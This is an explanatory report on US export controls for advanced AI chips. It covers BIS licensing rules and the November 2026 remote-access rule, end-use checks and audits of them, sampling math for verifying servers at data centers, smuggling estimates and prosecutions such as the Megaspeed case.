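# US Export-Control Checks on AI Chips in Overseas Data Centers

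## How do US export controls follow an AI chip after it leaves the country?

US export controls on AI chips are licensing rules that govern which foreign buyers may obtain the processors that train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes and enforces them as part of its wider work on "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. BIS began the current series of rules in October 2022, with China as the main target. BIS's stated reason, repeated in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is that large amounts of computing power can train AI models that support weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks.

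The rules let most of the world buy the chips, but customs checks at the port cannot control what happens to them afterward. A chip lawfully exported to a data center in one country can later move to another country or pass to a new owner. It can also stay where it is and be used over the network by a company that could not lawfully have bought it. The United States has tried to check on such chips by sending officers to visit buyers, pre-approving data centers, attaching security conditions to exports to the Gulf and, since November 2026, requiring suppliers to find out who a data center's customers are. All of these measures rely on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

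### Licenses and their conditions

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and most goods don't need one. BIS's guide *What is a reexport?* tells foreign companies that whether an item needs a license depends on its classification on the control list, the country of final destination, and the end user and end use. An item that needs no license for its destination may still need one because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

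BIS can attach conditions to a license that the exporter or the recipient must meet. For example, a January 2026 rule sets conditions on sales of some older AI chips to China. According to the Federal Register text, an exporter may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and a U.S. laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. According to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the conditions limit which cloud customers the Chinese buyer may serve, with restrictions on those whose ultimate parent is in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

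BIS can impose conditions such as a right of inspection or a reporting duty only through a license. An exporter generally doesn't need a license to sell to a buyer in Germany, for example, so BIS relies on the general rules of the EAR, which apply to the chip whether or not anyone applied for a license.

### Why the rules cover a chip that a foreign company owns

The EAR still apply to goods after they are sold. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists "all U.S. origin items wherever located" among the items under its jurisdiction. These items are legally "subject to the EAR", which means BIS may require a license to resell them, though not every resale needs one.

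Two events after the original export can trigger the license requirement. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without moving if its owner starts using it for something else. Both have led to penalties over chipmaking equipment. In February 2026, the US manufacturer Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed reexports of machines that they had partly built in the United States and finished in South Korea. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the company's compliance staff had treated the finished machines as foreign-made, and BIS rejected that reading. In January 2026, a European company settled for $1.5 million because its subsidiary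 in China had passed equipment already in the country to a factory on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face strict license requirements.

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and many of these chips never enter the United States. BIS can still regulate them under the foreign direct product rule, which extends its jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods derived from US technology. The version for advanced chips has a product test and a destination test. A chip meets the product test if it belongs to one of the controlled categories and is the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component, such as an essential machine, is itself such a product. The destination test requires knowledge that the chip is going to "any location worldwide", so almost any destination qualifies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS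 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026.

BIS enforces such rules on goods made in foreign plants. In June 2026 it fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under an older direct product rule aimed at the Chinese company Huawei. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software for Huawei or its affiliates, and the plants involved used equipment that counted as a direct product of US technology.

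Another provision, General Prohibition 10, bars anyone from buying, storing, using, financing or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection with it. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know of a violation or being aware that one is highly probable, according to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis. A data center that bought smuggled servers in good faith would therefore break the rules if it kept running them after it had good grounds to suspect their origin.

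These rules give the United States a legal claim on the chip, but they don't guarantee access to the building that houses it. The EAR authorize BIS to check on recipients abroad, both before it grants a license and after the goods have shipped, usually through an end-use check, which is a visit by US officials. The same passage requires those officials to act with due care and, as far as possible, within the host country's laws, and it gives them no power to enter private premises. BIS can put pressure on a company by fining it or cutting it off from further US exports. The second threat is probably the stronger one for a data center that needs the next generation of chips.

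### Which chips, countries and companies

The control list gives each type of item a code. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit assemblies that contain them under 4A090. Some servers sit under other codes, with the suffix ".z" to show that they meet the same description. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

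MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this number because each multiply-accumulate combines a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The later H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. Under the October 2023 version of the rule, chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled class, and the A100 is only 4 percent above that threshold. The rule also uses a second measure, TPP per unit of chip area, to cover smaller chips that buyers could combine.

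BIS also uses TPP to measure the combined capacity of many chips. The November 2026 rule on cloud access sets its threshold at 12,000,000 TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. The threshold equals about 2,400 A100s.

The EAR sort countries into lettered and numbered groups. Group D covers countries of concern, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the chip rules name Macau alongside D:5. Membership changes with foreign policy. BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, after the State Department had dropped it from the embargo list.

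Since November 2026, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk there of diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a place or user its authorization does not allow. Buyers in those five countries with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

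A Chinese company could get around country lists alone by opening a subsidiary in Frankfurt and ordering its chips there. BIS closed that route with a headquarters rule, in force since 17 November 2023. The rule requires a license for exports to any company that is headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself operates. Exporters came to doubt whether the rule was still in force after BIS stopped enforcing a later regulation that had absorbed part of it. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had never lapsed.

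Suppose a German company buys H100 servers for its own use, without a license, and a year later sells some of them to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Although the servers stay in the same city, the sale is an in-country transfer to an end user whose parent is in China, a D:5 country. The German company therefore needs US government permission, though US officials might not learn of the sale if it goes ahead without it.

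### Where a chip is, who controls it and what runs on it

A government checking whether a chip is still in its permitted use may be trying to establish any of three facts, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

An official can check a chip's location by visiting the data center and comparing serial numbers with the export paperwork, but a visit only confirms where the chip is on that day. The chip itself can also supply evidence of roughly where it is, a technique known as location verification.

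Inspecting a rack of servers does not show who controls the tenant using it, because control depends on ownership and contracts. The evidence comes from license applications, share registers, and know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier or cloud provider establishes who its customers are and who owns them. BIS tells exporters to treat it as a warning sign if they cannot find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. These checks depend on accurate records, so a smuggler with a shell company and a plausible address may pass them.

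The hardest thing to check is what the chip computes and for whom. With remote access, a customer rents computing power over a network and never possesses the hardware. BIS long advised that this service fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to it. According to the firm, BIS had seemed to think it needed a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The new rule's legal basis may therefore be challenged.

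The rule, which uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", requires a license when a data center anywhere provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing capacity to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It also covers chips already in place. If an operator starts to rent out that much capacity to such customers, the change of use counts as a transfer, even if the operator had no part in the original export. The license requirement depends on the customer's identity and the amount of capacity, neither of which shows what the customer runs. To learn that, someone has to inspect the workload or the operator's records, or take the customer's word. This matters because BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or posts to show to users. Customer checks alone cannot confirm that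 a data center qualifies for the exemption, because it depends on the computation itself.

### Timeline

- 7 October 2022: BIS released the rule that first placed controls on advanced computing chips and on their use in Chinese supercomputers.
- 25 October 2023: BIS published a broader version, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023); the headquarters rule took effect on 17 November.
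- October 2024: BIS created the Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) authorization, under which vetted foreign data centers could receive controlled chips without separate licenses.
- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.
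- July 2026: BIS issued a rule that gave the United Arab Emirates more favorable treatment.
- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule took effect; with it BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, removed Data Center VEU.

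## What happens in a Commerce Department end-use check, and how many are done?

An end-use check is either a pre-license check or a post-shipment verification. BIS uses a pre-license check to establish whether the buyer is a genuine and suitable business before deciding on a license application. In a post-shipment verification, officials visit after delivery to see whether the goods arrived and how the company uses them. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries that year. Only 54 were pre-license checks, so when BIS visits a buyer at all, the goods have usually already been delivered.

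### Choosing a shipment

BIS staff called export compliance specialists choose which shipments to check, with a supervisor's approval. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General described the process in its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covered checks connected with Russia and Belarus. The specialists search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for goods, buyers or destinations that seem risky, guided by priorities BIS issues each year. They may also pick exports that needed no license, so BIS can check on, for example, a German data center that bought its chips without one.

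Most of this search work is manual. Specialists go through millions of shipping records with filters and spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack." BIS refuses license applications for sensitive goods bound for Russia or Belarus, so the specialists were mainly looking for goods that might get there through a third country. Anyone looking for AI chips on their way to China has the same problem.

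Once a supervisor has approved a check, the specialist notifies the foreign company, its government or both, and the visiting officer makes arrangements through the US embassy. The specialist also tries to get papers from the exporter, such as the license with its conditions, the shipping documents and, if possible, pictures of the product. BIS doesn't require these papers, so an officer may arrive without them.

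### The visit

Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal year 2025. BIS's Sentinel program sends special agents from the United States to do checks in countries outside any officer's area. In the early 2000s, agents from the United States did most of the post-shipment checks, and embassy staff from the State Department or the Foreign Commercial Service did some, according to *Export Controls* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

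Under the guidelines that GAO summarized, officials must visit the company and find out whether the goods are there, whether the company can account for the entire shipment, and whether it uses the goods as the license stated. They must also note any sign of impropriety and any evasive answers. Special agents can make arrests and seize goods inside the United States, but they are not allowed to conduct investigations during checks abroad, so they see only what the company is willing to show them.

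Suppose that, out of millions of shipments, BIS happens to check the H100 servers bought by the German company in the earlier example. The company sold some of them to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese firm, so it can't produce the whole shipment when the officer asks to see it. The check would probably reveal the sale. If the company had instead kept the servers and rented them to the subsidiary over the network, the officer would find all of them there.

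It is harder to check whether a buyer is following conditions on a computer's use than to check that the computer is there. In 2004 Commerce had 54 standard license conditions, one of which might bar the buyer from connecting the equipment to a wide-area network without US permission. GAO surveyed the special agents who had done checks, and about two-thirds of those who replied found it easy to assess compliance for digital computers. About three-quarters did not find it easy for information systems, a category that includes software. The survey is more than twenty years old, but the same difference probably exists in AI data centers.

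### Ratings and their consequences

The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. A supervisor makes the final decision.

| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The company uses the goods in line with the license and the EAR | Nothing further |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of misuse, diversion or another violation | Put the company on the Watch List and open an investigative lead |
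| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Put the company on the Watch List and consider it for the Unverified List |

The Watch List is an internal list of companies to screen more closely when they appear in later license applications. An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry that may grow into a case.

An unfavorable check alone doesn't disqualify a company from getting its next license. A senior Commerce official told GAO that such a check was the opinion of two individuals, whereas several agencies decide on a license together. Officials also said that no closed enforcement case had started from a post-shipment check. A pre-license check has a more direct effect because the agencies can still refuse the license or add conditions if they continue to doubt the buyer.

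BIS adds a company to its public Unverified List when it can't confirm through a check that the company is legitimate and reliable. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) gives the usual reasons: officials find nobody at the address on the export papers, the company can't produce the goods or any evidence of where they went, or the host government fails to schedule the visit.

Companies on the list can still receive US goods, but BIS suspends their use of license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled goods without a license. They must also sign a statement before receiving goods that need no license, and the exporter must file an electronic record of each shipment. The Entity List is harsher because it requires a license for whatever items BIS specifies in the company's entry. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the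 Treasury can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

### China and the 60-day deadlines

BIS needs both the company and the host government to cooperate, and governments differ in how much they do. When GAO reviewed these checks in 2003, Hong Kong let US officials check whatever they wanted without notice. Russia did not require notice either, although its government bodies sometimes wanted advance clearance. India had denied access to some sites until May 2003. China required Commerce to follow a set procedure and limited the number of checks each year.

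A Chinese Ministry of Commerce official told GAO in September 2003 that the two governments were negotiating an arrangement to widen the range of goods open to inspection. They concluded it in 2004 as an end-use visit understanding, which gave the visits an agreed basis. BIS still depended on Chinese officials to schedule them, though, and a government that doesn't want a check can leave the request unanswered. In its 2022 rule, BIS listed unanswered requests and refusals to schedule a visit in good time among the reasons checks fail.

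On 7 October 2022, the day it released the first chip controls, BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and ShanghaiTech University, and removed nine others that it had verified. It also amended the Entity List criteria so that a company can be listed if its government persistently prevents a check, even if the company itself has done nothing wrong. BIS reasons that goods are at greater risk of diversion where it can't check on them.

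A memorandum issued the same day set the deadlines. According to an analysis on the legal-news site JD Supra, BIS starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if no check has taken place within 60 days of its request. If the company was listed because the host government did not cooperate, and another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of adding it to the Entity List. The second period began immediately for companies already on the Unverified List, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so their deadline fell in early December 2022. The policy shifted the burden of delay from BIS to Chinese companies, which could lose their US suppliers if Beijing did not schedule a visit.

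The number of checks in China rose sharply after the new policy took effect a week into fiscal year 2023. The inspector general's figures cover post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Verifications | Total exports to China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1,565,597 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2,067,020 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2,023,405 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1,907,162 |
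| 2024 | 174 | 1,786,369 |

These figures, from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), support the view that the deadlines worked, though not conclusively. China also lifted its pandemic border restrictions in January 2023, which would have made visits easier anyway. The totals include Hong Kong, where access had been easier, and some verifications that BIS approved never took place. BIS later removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after verifying them, which is further evidence of cooperation. The law-firm alert *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* linked the removals to the new policy.

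The situation in 2026 is less clear. At a House hearing in February, lawmakers asked whether Chinese authorities were delaying checks. According to the Lokmat Times, David Peters, the BIS assistant secretary for export enforcement, said he had "not yet seen evidence" of requests being blocked for long periods and agreed that year-long delays would not be reasonable. Such a delay would exceed both 60-day periods, yet Miller & Chevalier report that BIS added nobody to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. Either Beijing was scheduling checks on time or BIS was not enforcing the deadlines.

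### How many checks, and how many on AI chips?

BIS carried out 2,988 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year. The 2025 total of 1,840 is roughly a quarter higher. The annual report does not give the share that ended badly, but the inspector general audited Russia-related checks from part of the earlier period. Of 676 checks, officials rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

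BIS said that almost 20 percent of these checks were "non-favorable" and called this proof that checks are effective. But that figure includes the 14 percent of checks that officials could not complete, and they found signs of a violation in fewer than 6 percent. The earlier GAO study found a similar split, with 82 percent of checks favorable. Neither result can be applied to exports in general, because BIS deliberately chooses risky shipments to check.

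The share of trade that the checks cover is hard to determine. In calendar year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 license applications and did about six checks for every hundred. But many checks concern goods that never needed a license, so the share of licensed exports that BIS checks is lower. In China and Hong Kong, it approved about one verification for every 10,000 exports in fiscal year 2024. BIS objects to such comparisons because most US exports, such as farm goods, fall outside its jurisdiction or pose no security risk. That objection is fair, and a better comparison would be between the number of checks on advanced chips and the number of those chips shipped.

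BIS does not appear to have published a count of end-use checks on AI chips or data centers, or a figure for AI chip exports. Its annual report gives one total for checks on all goods. In the China audit, BIS had the inspector general redact the categories of goods. Congress may get more detail because a 2025 amendment to the export-control law requires BIS to send congressional committees annual reports related to end-use checks, according to Akin Gump's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025).

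The only indications of scale come from individual cases. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers worth $2.5 billion to China through companies in Southeast Asia. In the China audit, the 23 verifications that BIS approved but never carried out covered goods worth $1.75 million in total. The most valuable category was worth $664,000, so the skipped visits did not involve large orders of AI servers.

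### What auditors found and what BIS fixed

GAO's 2004 study remains the most detailed study of what happens during a visit. GAO staff read the reports on 428 post-shipment verifications from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 in countries of concern such as China, India and Russia. They also surveyed 35 special agents, 26 of whom replied, spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and watched a team at work in Russia.

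Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern over the period and verified about 6 percent of them. It attached conditions to 99 percent of the licenses, but the visits did little to show whether buyers followed them. Nine of the 25 companies said that US officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify compliance, and only five had a copy of the license. More than three-quarters of the agents reported no training in electronics, telecommunications or information security.

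Some of the favorable ratings were based on little evidence. Officials made 104 of the 428 visits to the importer's office rather than the company using the goods, and rated 57 of those favorable. They also gave favorable ratings in 62 cases where no agent had seen the item. In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras for demonstrations. All but one of the cameras were elsewhere in the country, and the agents relied on the company's account of how it was using them.

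Commerce had carried out all three of GAO's recommendations by 2006, according to GAO's follow-up. It revised its training and the checklist agents use. Agents must now take the license conditions with them, and a visit counts as successful only if they could check compliance. A new regulation also requires exporters to tell end users about the conditions in writing. A companion GAO review of exports related to cruise missiles and drones found that officials had made too few visits to know how widely buyers complied, a problem that Commerce could not fix by retraining agents.

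Most of the problems auditors later found were in the office work before and after the visit. The Commerce inspector general reported in 2020 that specialists chose shipments by different methods and that some checks had stayed open for years without a supervisor's final rating. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but in the later Russia audit, the inspector general's staff found that the resulting guides covered data entry and gave specialists no detailed help in choosing high-risk shipments.

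The auditors interviewed the eight specialists involved and reviewed 157 of the 676 checks, including every unfavorable or unverified one. Most of the specialists didn't know or use the main BIS document on priorities. One searched for shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The BIS case system was missing supporting records for 111 of the 157 checks. When the auditors asked for them, the specialists couldn't find any documents for seven checks, not even the trip report.

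Follow-up was also unreliable. BIS had opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. It never put 15 of the parties with unverified checks on the Watch List, and it added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them, in one case nearly two years after closing the check. Unverified checks seldom led to a public listing either. None of the 29 in fiscal year 2022 did, and only eight of the 65 in 2023 did. One company had not responded to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be based. The visiting officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it.

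The June 2026 audit covered all 642 verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Of these, 99 were still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which the auditors attributed to its weak supervision, not to Chinese obstruction. Specialists had not closed the other 76 within the required five or ten days, and half of those had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had failed to add the Chinese parties in 13 cases to the Watch List and to open investigative leads in five. The case system can't alert supervisors to overdue checks, so they have to look up each one by hand. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

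BIS corrected some of these failures during the audits. It put the parties in the 13 cases on the Watch List, opened leads on them, or both, and it flagged the end users in the 23 skipped checks for extra scrutiny. It also agreed to track each verification from approval to closure and to report regularly to the assistant secretary. It does not plan to add automatic reminders to the case system, which it intends to replace.

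BIS and its auditors still disagree about how important the checks are. Commerce objected in 2004 that a GAO study overstated their role in enforcing license conditions. GAO replied that Commerce's own guidance described them as the first line of defense once goods had left the country. In 2026 BIS likewise objected that checks are only one part of its enforcement work, although its *FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) had described them as a "critical element" of its efforts. The inspector general answered that checks are BIS's main way of verifying that goods have not been diverted.

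BIS also rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. It argued that a fixed number would push officers to rush their visits. The auditors disagreed because BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan. Without such an estimate, it is hard to judge whether 1,840 checks a year is far too few or nearly enough.

### Officers and budgets

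Few people do this work. BIS told the inspector general that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations, three of them set up in 2022. BIS did not name the locations or the countries each officer covers. The most recent list in the audits is GAO's from 2004, when Commerce had officers in Beijing and Dubai and was sending others to Moscow, New Delhi and Hong Kong. At the February 2026 hearing, the Democratic congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove still put the number of officers at 11. If 11 officers did 88 percent of the checks in 2025, each did nearly 150, or about three a week, which leaves little time to check a large data center.

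BIS's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have raised its number of officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress increased the agency's budget by $44 million, or 23 percent, which implies a total of around $235 million, and BIS began hiring agents and overseas officers. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The president's budget for 2027 would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and officials abroad from 25 to 65. The figure of 25 is more than twice Kamlager-Dove's count from five months earlier, so it may include posts that BIS has funded but not yet filled.

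BIS requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the whole agency, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The request includes 290 more agents in the United States and 38 engineers, who would advise on licenses and testify in criminal cases.

At the 2025 pace per officer, 65 officers could do about 9,600 checks a year, roughly five times the 2025 total. BIS has not explained how it arrived at 65. GAO found that the agency's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and estimated its staffing needs one budget at a time.

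## Can the United States tell where exported chips are?

An officer who visits a data center can learn a lot about whether the chips are there without looking at all of them. Suppose that a site in Malaysia declares 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and that 63 of those servers, about 5 percent, are gone. The officer draws servers at random from the declared list and asks to see each one. The chance that her sample includes at least one missing server is about

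1 − (1 − d/N)^n

where N is the number of servers on the list, d is the number missing and n is the number she asks to see. The part in parentheses is the chance that any one draw is a server that is still there, in this case 1 − 63/1,250, or 0.9496. Raised to the power n, it gives the chance that every server she asks for is there. With 58 servers that chance is about 5 percent, so she has a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. The formula slightly understates her chance because it allows her to draw the same server twice. The exact figure is about 95.4 percent.

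The sample she needs depends mainly on the share of servers missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. At a site ten times as large, 58 servers would again give her about a 95 percent chance, although 5 percent of that site would be about 5,000 chips. Small losses are much harder to find. The formula gives these results for the site with 1,250 servers:

| Servers missing | Chips missing | Chance of finding a gap with 58 servers | Servers needed for a 95% chance |
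|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (10%) | 1,000 | 99.8% | 29 |
| 63 (5%) | 504 | 95% | 58 |
| 13 (1%) | 104 | 45% | 287 |

At ten minutes per server, checking 58 servers would take nearly ten hours. That is a long visit but feasible, even for an officer who has to do about three checks a week.

### When a sample is enough

The 95 percent figure is correct only if the list is accurate. If the operator wrote the list and left out the servers that went to China, the officer will still find everything on it in its place. She needs a separate count from the sellers to check the list, and she may not have one. The chipmaker may not have a count either. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that the company sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud providers. According to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are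 reaching China despite US export curbs*, he said that Nvidia has very little visibility beyond its direct customers.

The officer must also be free to pick any server. If the operator keeps her out of one hall, and all 63 missing servers belong in that hall, she won't discover that any are missing, however many she checks elsewhere. Nvidia had a similar problem at a data center in Malaysia, where its visitors could not get permission to open certain boxes. BIS officers may be better placed to insist, but they can't force entry either.

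Serial numbers are another weak point because the number on a server's case identifies only the case, and the chips inside could have been swapped. To identify the chips, an officer has to open the server or query them with software, which usually runs on the operator's machines. A smuggler who expects a visit has good reason to tamper with whatever the officer will read.

Finally, BIS can discover the loss only if it chooses to inspect the site. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of visiting this data center in a given year. Its chance of discovering the loss is then 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent. Checking all 1,250 servers would raise that only to 10 percent, while visiting twice as many sites would raise it to 19 percent. Not knowing which sites to visit is probably a bigger problem for BIS than miscounting servers.

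### Estimates of smuggling

No government publishes a count of AI chips smuggled into China, so outside researchers have to estimate it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known estimate in a June 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Using public evidence such as press reports of individual deals, they estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The study is good evidence that smuggling was substantial, but its range is too wide to establish how large it was.

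A 2025 Financial Times investigation, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China over three months through ports in Southeast Asia. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that is about 33,000 chips, close to the 35,000 per quarter implied by Grunewald and Fist's median. The match is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because the two figures cover different periods and smuggled chips don't sell at list price.

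Nvidia disputes that the trade matters. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the company said in October 2026 that the authorities and the press had found only insignificant diversion, "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing computing capacity. That comparison counts only known cases, which are presumably the smaller part of the trade. If 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s, they would be enough for nearly 190 clusters of the size at which BIS now requires a license for remote access. That is a lot of computing power, even if it is a modest share of China's total.

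In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but at the Senate hearing in December 2026 he told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### Criminal cases

By November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Most of the charges were still unproven. The main cases involve different routes, which determine whether an officer visiting a foreign data center could have noticed anything.

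BIS had no site to check in the case that prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, which they made public in December 2025, because no foreign data center had declared the chips. Prosecutors allege that a network tried to send at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China from warehouses in the United States. The alleged plot involved a logistics company in Hong Kong and an AI company in China. According to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, the owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty, and the authorities detained two other men.

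In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted a group for allegedly smuggling chips to China through third countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The defendants in the largest case, the $2.5 billion one from March 2026, include a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Soon afterward Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to suspend all licenses for Nvidia's AI chips and servers bound for China and Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the authorities arrested a Californian they accuse of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips.

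Foreign customs services also find shipments. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips. The servers had arrived from one Asian country under a false description and were about to leave for another, according to the Associated Press report *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Fortune, 2026). Malaysia has required permits for such exports since July 2025. The seizure is small compared with the American cases, but Malaysia stopped the servers before they left the country, whereas prosecutors usually act months or years later.

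Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers typically use a shell company or distributor to import chips legally into a third country, then relabel them and ship them to China, after which the company disappears. An officer who then visited the address would find nobody there and learn that something was wrong, but the chips would be gone. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, he said.

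### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is a better test of inspection than these cases because several parties visited the company while it was still operating. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it grew out of an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created in 2023. The New York Times alleged in October 2025 that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. The difference matters legally because BIS did not yet require licenses for remote access.

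Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but it had Chinese customers. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites reports that Alibaba was the largest and had lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed had become Nvidia's biggest buyer in Southeast Asia by December 2025.

According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police followed up with an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The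 statement's timeline does not give the results of the check, such as how many chips the agents saw.

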